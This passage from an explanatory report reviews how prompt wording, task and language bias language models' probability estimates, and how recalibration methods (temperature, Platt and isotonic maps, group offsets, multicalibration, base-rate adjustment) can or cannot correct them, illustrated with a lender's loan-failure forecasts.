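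Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. Five models classified legal texts, such as contract clauses. One version of the prompt offered two options, "Valid" or "Void", while others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, replacing the two options with a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "Void" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, though one model was an exception when asked whether it disagreed.

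Braun's published counts suggest that the models reject whatever statement the question contains, whereas people tend to agree with it. A preference for the word "no" fits the counts less well. If the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", then "no" means that the clause is valid, so a model drawn to "no" would choose "valid" more often than it did with two neutral options. GPT-4o chose the equivalent of "valid" less often, 1,476 times out of 3,394 compared with 2,129 with the neutral options, and the other four models changed in the same direction. Alternatively, the models may have favoured "valid" in the neutral version because it came first in the list.

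Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. But each of those languages had only one task, while English had seven, so the tasks might explain the difference from English. All the tasks used legal texts.

When models compare quantities, they tend to err towards the comparison word in the prompt. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 arithmetic problems about two people and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came in 14 versions, most of which put "more", "less" or "equal" into the question or a nearby sentence. The researchers counted how often each model gave each answer when that answer was wrong. With neutral wording, the models rarely answered "equal" by mistake. When the prompt contained "equal", one model gave that answer in 94% of the cases where it was wrong.

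The larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were generally steadier, and reasoning before answering reduced the effect. Current models would probably get these sums right, but because the questions have correct answers, the study still shows that wording can cause errors and not just inconsistency. Mentioning a person's race or gender made the errors more lopsided, which would be a serious problem in lending. *FramingQA* (2026) found a related effect in law, medicine, finance and robotics: models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts depending on whether the question named the right option or a wrong one.

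Wording also affects how much social bias an audit finds. Lim, Kim and Whang (*DeFrame*, 2026) gave eight models questions about social stereotypes where the text didn't give enough information to choose between two people. The measured bias was on average twice as large when the question was phrased negatively. A lender that checks for discrimination only by asking who is likely to repay might miss a bias that appears when it asks who is likely to default.

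Some changes of wording have only a small effect. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 models assigned percentages to probability words. The difference in how they treated positive and negative words averaged about 2 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the models explained their answers first. Cho and Koshiyama tried short, standard and long versions of their general instructions, and the sign of the bias stayed the same in every case.

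### Advice instead of probabilities

Cho and Koshiyama also ran a pilot in which seven models answered other kinds of question about ten scenarios. In one version, the models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. In another, they rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks. The researchers put these ratings into the same Skew formula. The models' scores for probability questions had ranged from +5 to +13. For recommendations, six of the seven scored between −13 and −70, and for significance, all seven scored between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as a bias that changes sign with the task.

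However, the formula works only when the two numbers should sum to 100. The chances of passing and not passing an exam should sum to 100, but ratings of two courses of action need not. One scenario asks whether a council should approve a bike lane proposal as it stands or set it aside for further study. A model that favors amending the proposal might rate approval at 40 and further study at 20. The formula gives −40, which would count as cautious in the paper, even though the model rated approval above delay. Similarly, a model that rates opportunities and risks at 70 each scores +40, which would count as optimistic. So the pilot shows that most of these models don't recommend either option strongly and that they rate both opportunities and risks as important. It doesn't show one quantity changing direction.

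The comparison has another weakness. The probability scores come from all 60 scenarios, while the other scores come from only ten.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that provides better evidence about advice. It uses 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version of the prompt says there is a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version says there is a 40% chance that the investment won't lead to one. Each scenario had gain, loss and neutral versions at four levels of probability from 20% to 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

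The answer differed in 32.4% of cases between the gain version of the prompt, which stated the chance of success, and the loss version, which stated the chance of failure. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of cases, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. The loss version also raised the average risk rating, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 when it was 80%.

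Random variation accounts for only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same version changed the answer 7% of the time, and switching between the gain and loss versions changed it 34% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the answers to matched gain and loss versions differed only 6.7% of the time.

The prompt supplied the probability, so the models didn't have to estimate it, and a recalibration layer would have had nothing to correct. If the lender asks the model for advice, the wording can affect the decision even when the probability is accurate. This can't happen if the lender takes only a probability from the model and compares it with a threshold in software.

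The study can't show which version produced better advice, because the scenarios don't include how much each outcome matters to the person. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may also be signalling worry about it, in which case more cautious advice could be reasonable.

### Language

Skew hardly changes with language. Cho and Koshiyama ran their 60 scenarios on seventeen models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, translating the instructions as well. The standard deviation of scores was 7.2 points across models within one language, and 1.5 points across the six languages for one model. No model's skew changed sign between languages.

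Some individual models shifted more. Mistral Small's Skew rose from +9.6 in English to +20.1 in Chinese, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from +13.1 to +7.2. A lender therefore couldn't use the same adjustment for Chinese with every model.

Other research has found much larger language effects on a different quantity, a model's confidence that its own answer is right. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages across two benchmarks. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. On the benchmark with 15 languages, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. It was 10.5% in Portuguese and 30.9% in Korean.

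The size of the gap depends on the model. For Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, the error was only 1.6 points higher outside English, and for Olmo3 it was slightly lower. The direction of the bias also varies. LLaMA3 was generally underconfident outside English, while Aya, a family of models designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A correction would have to raise LLaMA3's confidence and lower Aya's.

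These results don't contradict Cho and Koshiyama's, because Skew and calibration error measure different things. For example, a model could be right 80% of the time in both English and Korean. In English, it gives its answers an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being wrong, but in Korean it gives 50% for each. Both pairs sum to 100%, so Skew is zero in both languages, even though the model is 30 points underconfident in Korean. In practice, accuracy also varies by language. LLaMA3 answered 61% of the questions correctly in English and an average of 41% in the other languages, so a model with the same confidence in every language would be badly calibrated in some of them.

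The two studies also tested different models on different tasks. Zhou and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and read confidence from token probabilities. Most of Cho and Koshiyama's models were larger, and all of them wrote out a percentage. Neither study measured whether the same model overstates or understates the risk of real events by different amounts in different languages, which the lender needs to know.

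A single case can also involve more than one language. A bank might use English instructions to assess a loan file in Hindi. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the languages of the question and the answer, and the language in which they asked the model whether its answer was true. Across ten small open models and six languages, changing only the last of these shifted the average calibration error for the same answers by up to 4 percentage points. Individual cases could change far more. One correct answer in French received a confidence of 1.00 when the model was asked in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was asked in Chinese or Hindi.

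Changing the language can also change decisions. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), four models chose the better of two responses, and 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices changed when the researchers presented the same material in Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English. Some of these changes may come from errors in the translations, which a model produced, but the effect remained after the researchers excluded translations that an automatic check had flagged as risky.

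Cho and Koshiyama left region-specific institutions out of their scenarios to make translation easier, so their results could miss a large effect of language. Real cases involve many such institutions, and *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that models can treat the language of a request as a clue to the country and its rules. A model that reads a loan file in Spanish from a business in Texas might assume the insolvency law of Spain or Mexico. That could change its estimate of the risk without affecting whether its probabilities of failure and repayment sum to 100%.

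### How many corrections would a lender need?

The case for separate corrections is strongest when the model changes. A lender that replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have to reverse its correction for asked-event bias, and the Qwen3 results suggest that even a different size of the same model could require a new one. The case is probably next strongest when the form of the question changes. The lender controls both the model and the question, so it can choose one model version, one prompt and one answer format, and fit the layer to that combination.

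The lender can't choose its customers' industries or languages in the same way. It is much less certain whether these need separate corrections, because most studies that cover many subjects or languages lack real outcomes, and most of those with outcomes measure a model's confidence in its own answers. The small differences in Skew don't justify assuming that one correction will work for both restaurants and software firms, or for files in both English and Korean. A lender with enough finished loans can check this by averaging the signed errors separately for each group.

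## What can standard recalibration correct when outcomes are known?

A lender with enough finished loans can fit a recalibration layer to their outcomes. Standard layers work well when the model's error depends only on its estimate, for example when it understates every loan's chance of failure by a similar amount. If the estimates are too low for restaurants and too high for software firms, the layer also needs each borrower's industry as an input, and the lender needs outcomes from every industry.

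### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

Temperature scaling fits only the slope b, usually written as 1/T, where T is the temperature:

logit(adjusted p) = logit(stated p) / T.

A T above 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to minimise log loss on the labelled cases. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the forecast probability of what happened, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

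The logit of 50% is 0, and 0 divided by any T is 0, so a forecast of 50% stays at 50%, and no temperature can move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. If a model forecasts a 45% chance of failure for loans that fail 55% of the time, temperature scaling can move the forecast close to 50% but not past it.

Platt scaling fits the intercept a as well as the slope b, so it can move forecasts across 50% and correct a one-way shift.

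Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower adjusted one. The analyst sorts the finished loans by stated probability and calculates the actual failure rate at each level. Wherever a higher level failed less often than the level below it, the analyst merges the two and assigns both their combined failure rate, repeating this until the rates never fall as the stated probability rises. The adjusted probabilities form a staircase that can follow any rising curve, even when the model's probabilities are too low in some ranges and too high in others. However, this method needs more data, and it gives some loans the same probability even though the model ranked one above the other.

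The invented model B from the first section understated the chance of failure by 8 points in each of four groups of 100 loans. This is what the three maps do when an analyst fits them to those 400 loans:

| Loans that failed | Stated by model B | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| 25% | 17% | 27% | 30% | 25% |
| 45% | 37% | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| 70% | 62% | 58% | 66% | 70% |
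| Mean signed error (points) | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The best temperature, 1.6, removes only half of the average error, and it lowers the estimate for the riskiest group from 62% to 58% when it should have raised it to 70%. The best Platt map (a = 0.29, b = 0.73) gets the average right but leaves errors of about 2 to 5 percentage points in each group, because an error that is constant in percentage points is not constant in logits. Isotonic regression matches every group exactly, but it was tested on the same loans it was fitted to. With a 20% threshold, any of the three methods would lead the lender to review the right groups and reduce its costs from 225 units to 200.

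On real data, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression may matter little. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) recalibrated forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. The Brier score was 0.07573 with Platt scaling and 0.07556 with isotonic regression.

Temperature scaling can correct a different error, hedging. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. The paper's forecasting system ends with a Platt map that pushes forecasts away from 50%.

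Changing the spread of the forecasts is enough to remove a directional bias caused by hedging. Suppose a model forecasts 40% for events that happen 20% of the time and 60% for events that happen 80% of the time. If three quarters of the events are of the unlikely kind, its average signed error is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = +10 points. A temperature of 0.29 corrects both forecasts and so brings the average error to zero. An intercept fitted alone would also bring the average error to zero, but it would lower every forecast, including the 60% forecasts that were already too low.

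None of these maps can be more accurate than the labels it is fitted to. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a matter of record, but labels for things like whether a comment is toxic often depend on judgment. Dogah tested small, older language models on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one followed from the other. People often disagreed, and when the label was the majority view, both temperature scaling and isotonic regression left the models too confident compared with the spread of opinion.

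### Why a uniform shift is easy to correct

The clearest success of standard recalibration comes from medicine and doesn't involve a language model. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) the chance that a patient's heart pumps too weakly. They tested it on 4,092 patients from three clinical sites that supplied no training data. Its predictions averaged 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition, so the average signed error was almost +20 percentage points.

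The error came from how the researchers trained the network. Few patients have the condition, so they showed the network extra copies of those patients' examples and gave errors on them more weight. If every sick patient appears k times in the training data and every healthy patient once, the odds of sickness among patients with any particular ECG rise by a factor of k. This raises every logit by ln(k), so subtracting ln(k) from each one corrects the error. Here the logits were about 2.01 too high, so the network overstated the odds by a factor of about 7.5. The spread of its forecasts needed almost no change.

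Ozek and colleagues fitted a Platt map to 3,295 other patients and applied it to the 4,092. The average prediction fell to 8.6%, and the Brier score improved from 0.121 to 0.061. The ranking of patients stayed the same, and so did the decisions, because the researchers' original threshold of 45% became about 10%. The correction matters for anyone who sets a threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. For example, if doctors had used the raw predictions to order a heart scan for every patient with a risk of 10% or more, they would have scanned patients whose true risk was only about 1.5%.

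This was an easy case because the distortion was nearly the same for every patient, and the researchers had scan results for all 3,295 patients they used to fit the map. Weak hearts were also almost equally common among those patients (8.71%) and the patients they tested it on (8.72%). In a clinic where weak hearts were more common for reasons that an ECG doesn't reveal, the same intercept would make the predictions too low.

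Current language models can make a similar error. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were systematically too low. Their Brier scores were not significantly better than a forecaster's who always says 50%. A Platt map brought their calibration close to that of models the researchers had trained for the task, without changing the ranking.

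However, the researchers had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, and the databases they came from are less balanced. The models' probabilities may have been too low partly because they reflected a lower base rate of true hypotheses, as would be reasonable in an ordinary laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, a laboratory that applied the benchmark's Platt map to its own hypotheses would get probabilities that were too high, because the map's intercept depends on the base rate of the cases used to fit it as well as on the model.

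### Errors that cancel out

Now suppose the lender's model is wrong in opposite directions for two industries. Software firms fail 10 points less often than it says, and restaurants fail 10 points more often. At every stated probability, the lender has equal numbers of each:

| Stated chance of failure | Software firms that fail | Restaurants that fail | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 15% |
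| 25% | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Taken together, the loan predictions are perfectly calibrated. The average signed error and the ECE are both zero, so a recalibration layer fitted to all the loans changes nothing. The best temperature is 1, the best Platt map has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the best isotonic curve is a straight line.

With a 20% threshold, the lender still makes the wrong decisions. It skips the review of a restaurant loan with a stated risk of 15% and a true risk of 25%, which loses an expected 0.25 units, as in the first section. It also reviews a software firm's loan with a stated risk of 25% and a true risk of 15%. The review has an expected cost of 0.85 units and skipping it would cost 0.60, so the lender loses another 0.25. Data from more finished loans wouldn't help, because recalibration has to give a restaurant and a software firm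 the same number if both have a stated risk of 15%.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated how likely the small open model Qwen3-8B was to have answered a question correctly, and corrected these estimates separately for each topic. On computer-security questions with a corrected estimate between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time, so the estimates appear well calibrated. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when its written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise, even though the average estimate was about 76% in both cases.

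### Corrections that use the group

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate map for each group. In the invented example, a map for restaurants would raise 15% to 25% and a map for software firms would lower it to 5%. But each map is fitted only to its own group's outcomes, so a small group gets an unreliable map.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a compromise called hierarchical Platt scaling. All groups share the same intercept and slope, and each group s also gets its own offset, δ:

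logit(adjusted p) = a + b × logit(stated p) + δ_s.

The fitting procedure minimizes the log loss plus a penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared offsets. If a group has only a few outcomes, the penalty keeps its offset close to zero, so the group mostly uses the shared map. The offset can move further from zero if the group has many outcomes. In the restaurant example, the offset would be positive for restaurants and negative for software firms.

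Murphy grouped forecasting questions by their nine sources, which included prediction markets and economic databases. The forecasts were overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. An offset can correct such errors only to the extent that they are in the same direction. If a group's forecasts are too extreme at both ends, the group needs its own slope.

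Recalibration brought no statistically clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in that comparison, even though the test may have favoured recalibration because the fitting data could include the same question on other dates. Preliminary results for another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the model had seen the market's forecast and 1.48 when it hadn't. The hierarchical version added 0.98 and 1.80, so its offsets contributed only about 0.3 points.

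A correction can remove a large bias and still improve the Brier score only slightly. Removing model B's entire 8-point bias would lower its Brier score by only 0.08² = 0.0064 and raise its Brier Index by about 0.7 points. A test on a few hundred questions could easily miss a gain that small, though the same correction would eliminate all of the lender's avoidable costs. Comparing the signed errors before and after applying a map shows whether it has removed a directional bias.

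Tiwari and colleagues made a similar compromise when they combined language models' forecasts with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. They estimated how much weight to give each forecast, once across all question sources and once for each source alone, and then mixed the two estimates. For a source with n resolved questions, its own estimate had a share of n/(n + 50), which is one sixth with 10 questions and 90% with 450. Using separate weights for each source helped, but less than including the language models' forecasts did.

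Groups can overlap. A loan file might come from a restaurant, be written in Spanish and belong to a new business, and the lender may want the average signed error to be zero in all three groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) calls this group-conditional unbiasedness. A single logistic regression can achieve it by adding a term to the logit for each group that a loan belongs to, so this file would get three terms.

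Even so, a group's average can hide errors that matter at the threshold. The model might understate the risk of restaurants with low scores and overstate it for those with high scores, so that the average error for restaurants is zero while many loans around 20% are on the wrong side. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement, which asks for calibration at every stated probability within every group. The basic algorithm works like this:

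1. Round all the probabilities to a grid, such as multiples of 5%.
2. For every combination of a group and a probability, find the gap between that probability and the share of those loans that failed.
3. Square each gap, multiply it by the share of all loans in that combination, and pick the largest result.
4. Change the probability of the loans in that combination to their actual failure rate, and round again.
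5. Repeat until every group's remaining error is below a chosen limit.

Suppose 100 restaurants and 100 software firms all have a stated risk of 15%, but 25 of the restaurants and 5 of the software firms fail. The algorithm changes the stated risk to the actual failure rate for one group and then the other, giving 25% for restaurants and 5% for software firms. If the lender adds Spanish-language files as a third group, correcting them may change the figures for some of the restaurants, in which case the algorithm has to correct the restaurants again. The corrections can't continue forever, because each one lowers the Brier score on the loans used for fitting, apart from small rounding effects.

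That guarantee doesn't extend to new loans. Some combinations contain very few cases. If two of the six restaurants at 15% happened to fail, the algorithm could move every restaurant at 15% to 33%. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting larger sets at once, such as all restaurants at or below 15% instead of only those at exactly 15%.

Multicalibration also covers only the groups someone chooses to include. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model label features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and added these as groups alongside the topics. This reduced the Brier score on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0% across four benchmarks. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no topic information. If a lender can see the model's reasoning, features like these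 might reveal errors that a breakdown by industry would miss.

### Using a map in another language

A recalibration map would be more useful if it could be fitted where outcomes are plentiful and applied where they are few. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested this in English and 13 other languages. They used 25 decision models, language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, and measured how well the top answer's probability matched the model's accuracy.

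In the 13 other languages, the average ECE was 4.1% without correction. A temperature fitted to 500 labelled questions in each language reduced it to 2.9%, but one fitted to only 50 left it at 4.1%. The temperature fitted to English reduced it to 3.8%, but the models went from 2.7 points overconfident to 2.1 points underconfident.

The average combines very different results across models. The English temperature reduced the ECE from 4.0% to 3.0% for models built on Gemma 4 and from 4.6% to 3.1% for those built on Qwen3.8. For the two built on Qwen3.5, it increased the ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%, and even a temperature fitted to 500 questions in the new language left it at 8.9%. Those two models could account for up to half of the average underconfidence. Using the English temperature was therefore better than no correction for most models but much worse for two, and a user without labels in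 the new language couldn't tell whether it would help their model.

Temperature scaling also can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the models' confidence did this less well in Tamil than in English. With the threshold set for 95% accuracy in each language, the models answered 85% of the English questions but only 60% of the Tamil ones. Recalibration can show that the English threshold is wrong for Tamil, but it can't increase the share of Tamil questions the models can answer at that accuracy.

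In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) found that ranking and calibration can change separately. They trained a small program on French questions only to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was right, then tested it in other languages. Its ranking was generally worse in languages less similar to French, while its calibration changed less predictably. The researchers suggest that calibration depends more on how often the model is right, which varied a lot between languages. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 38% of the time in English and 14% in Japanese. The same problem arises when the ECG map is used in a clinic where the condition is more common.

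### Confidence in an answer is a different target

Most of this evidence about topics and languages concerns maps that correct a model's confidence in its own answers. Such a map can still leave the probabilities the model assigns to failure wrong.

A model's confidence in its answers can be calibrated even when it consistently understates the chance of failure. Suppose a model answers "fail" when it puts the chance of failure above 50% and "survive" otherwise. It states a 30% chance of failure in half of its cases and a 70% chance in the other half, so it is always 70% confident in its answer. If the true chances are 40% and 80%, its "survive" answers are right 60% of the time and its "fail" answers are right 80% of the time. Overall, it is right 70% of the time, which matches its confidence, even though every stated chance of failure is 10 points too low.

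Reducing overconfidence has opposite effects on these two forecasts too. Lowering confidence from 70% to 60% would move the 30% forecast up to 40% and the 70% forecast down to 60%. This would reduce the error in the first forecast and double it in the second.

The difference matters less when nearly all the probabilities are below 50%, as they are for most loans. A model that understates the probability of failure is then overconfident about survival, and reducing that overconfidence raises the probability of failure. But if a question has several possible answers, as many in the language study did, overconfidence in the top answer doesn't show which events the model overstates. The reduction in ECE from 4.1% to 2.9% is good evidence that confidence needs a separate correction in each language, but it doesn't show whether the probability of a loan failing also needs one.

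### When better probabilities don't improve the estimate

Institutions also use probabilities to calculate totals and compare groups, and the results can be wrong even when the probabilities are calibrated. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, studied researchers who infer people's race from their names to estimate differences between groups. The study used a sample of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points.

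One common method treats each person's probability of being Black as a weight. Someone with a probability of 80% counts as 0.8 of a person in the average for Black voters and 0.2 in the average for White voters. Each average then includes some people from the other group, which makes the gap between the averages look smaller. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of Black and White voters, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives everyone a probability of either 80% or 20%. If party doesn't depend on the classifier's score among people of the same race, this method would estimate a gap of 19 points when the true gap is 53. In the study, it understated the gap by 58% to 81%.

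Pipal and colleagues got much closer with BIRDiE, a statistical method that models race and party together. When they gave it race probabilities based only on surnames and addresses, its estimates were not distinguishable from the true gap. When they updated those probabilities with language models' guesses about each voter's race, the share of voters whose most likely race was correct rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but the estimated gap was 3.4 to 5.4 points too small. The language models had also read the surnames, so the combined probabilities counted the same evidence twice and were overconfident.

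Recalibrating the combined probabilities on a separate set of voters improved the predictions of each person's race, but BIRDiE's estimate was still no less biased than it had been with surnames and addresses alone. The researchers could tell this only because they knew the voters' stated race and could calculate the true gap.

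## Can a recalibration layer be fitted without outcomes?

A lender with no finished loans has every loan file and the model's probability for each, but can't tell from these alone whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Any method that fits a recalibration layer without outcomes therefore has to rely on an assumption instead. For a lender, the most useful substitute for outcomes is a reliable failure rate for each type of business. The lender can use it to correct the model's average error for that type, but not errors that differ between businesses of the same type.

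### Why the model's scores are not enough

Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 restaurant loans a 17% chance of failing, and either 170 or 250 of them could fail. The loan files and forecasts are the same in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same adjusted probability, even with more loans or a better algorithm. Whether it returns 17% or 25%, it will be off by 8 points in one of the two cases.

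In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for the related problem of estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new setting from labelled cases in the old setting and unlabelled cases in the new one. That accuracy depends on how likely each outcome is for each new case, which even unlimited data of both kinds do not determine. Every method therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how the new cases differ from the old ones.

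Using guesses in place of outcomes, such as an analyst's or a second model's predictions of which loans will fail, doesn't remove the difficulty. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) constructs an example with one annotator of unknown reliability, in which the same data are consistent with a calibration error of either 12.5% or 15.6%.

Unlabelled scores can still show how models differ. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) uses them to estimate how much a model favours one language relative to other models, but notes that the absolute level of the scores remains unknown. Inverted pairs also leave the absolute level unknown.

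### Recentring on a neutral input or a batch

The simplest methods assume that an unbiased model would favour each possible answer equally on average. Contextual calibration, introduced by Tony Zhao and colleagues in 2021, replaces the case with neutral text such as "N/A" and treats any preference in the model's output as bias. If the model gives "fail" 15% and "survive" 85% for an empty loan file, the method divides the probability of failure in each real case by 0.15 and the probability of survival by 0.85, then rescales the two to sum to one. *Batch Calibration* (2023) instead averages the model's score for each answer over a batch of real cases and subtracts that average from the answer's score in each case. With two possible answers, each method adds the same constant to every logit, so each is a recalibration layer with a slope of 1 and an intercept equal to that constant.

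Their assumption suits benchmarks with equal numbers of each answer, but not lending. Suppose 10% of loans fail, and the model gives half of them a 5% chance of failing and the other half 25%. The average forecast is 15%, 5 points too high. Batch calibration would change the two forecasts to 28% and 72%, which average 50%, raising the error from 5 points to 40. A lender that reviews loans with forecasts above 20% would then review every loan. Contextual calibration could do similar damage. A 15% chance of failure may be a sensible estimate when the model has no information about a business, but the method would treat it as bias and raise every real forecast of 15% to 50%.

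*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) lists the assumption that answers are equally common as its main limitation and says that earlier methods share it. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) takes its averages from about 100 questions and explicitly requires equal numbers of each answer, so it needs labels to select the questions.

When the assumption holds, recentring on a batch can work well. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied models that gave mostly the same answer to every query after seeing a few labelled examples. The correct answers were evenly split between the two options. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 such cases, while batch calibration restored the balance between answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the query after the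 shared bias was removed.

Neutral text can also give a wrong estimate of a model's bias even when the questions are balanced. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, contextual calibration, which estimates bias from neutral text, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on four-option questions by 10 to 14 points, while batch calibration changed it by less than one point. When they reused their own corrections, at least 80% of the benefit remained in only 10% of transfers to a different model or prompt and 22% of transfers to a different dataset.

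Adding a constant to the logits cannot change which loans the model ranks as riskier. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a model that is right on only 30% of two-way choices because its ranking is in the wrong direction. Recentring raises its accuracy only to 50%, the level of random guessing. Reversing the ranking requires a negative slope, and they need labelled examples to fit one.

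### Estimating a change in the base rate

Another group of methods starts from labelled cases and assumes that only the base rate has changed since. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that uses a model to sort customer messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. The complaints look the same as before, but there are more of them. Statisticians call this label shift.

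Suppose 20% of a lender's past loans failed. The model rated 80% of the failing loans as high-risk, along with 20% of those that survived, so 50% of high-risk loans failed and 6% of low-risk ones did. The lender's calibrated forecasts are therefore 50% and 6%. In a recession, the share of new loans with the high-risk rating rises from 32% to 44%. An algorithm that Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, based on a technique called expectation–maximisation (EM), estimates the new failure rate like this:

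1. Average the original forecasts over the new loans: 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 6% = 25%.
2. Divide the odds of failure at this new rate by the odds at the old rate of 20%, and multiply the odds of each original forecast by the result. The forecasts become 58% and 8%.
3. Average the adjusted forecasts to get a better estimate of the failure rate, here 30%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

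The estimate settles at 40%, with forecasts of 73% for high-risk loans and 14% for low-risk ones. These figures are correct if the model still rates 80% of failing loans and 20% of surviving ones as high-risk.

But the lender may instead have started lending to riskier businesses, while businesses of each kind fail as often as before. Then the original forecasts of 50% and 6% are still right, and the new failure rate is 25%, not 40%. The new loan files and scores could be identical in both situations. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that gives the right answer in one situation must give the wrong answer in the other. Higher interest rates could also make every business more likely to fail without changing its loan file, and then the scores wouldn't change.

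Companies that use a language model to grade other models' answers often correct the results under a similar assumption, that the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on new answers as on the labelled ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this reasonable when the model and the prompt stay the same, but warns that the correction can fail otherwise. A lender has more reason to worry, because a recession may change which industries its borrowers come from, and the model's errors may differ between industries.

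A language model used without training on past loans has no old base rate to start from. Iqbal and colleagues substitute the model's own average forecast on a set of unlabelled cases, which makes the method unsuitable for correcting a bias the model had from the start. If the model's forecasts average 15% when 10% of loans fail, the algorithm uses 15% as the old failure rate and leaves every forecast unchanged as long as the mix of loans stays the same.

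They tested the method on Jev, the commercial model built to return typed decisions, with five public datasets. They resampled the data so that only the frequency of each answer changed, as the method assumes. The correction reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled data reduced the error much more. The result is in line with *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which argues that all methods of this type assume the classifier's probabilities are already close to the observed frequencies.

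### Agreement among the model's own answers

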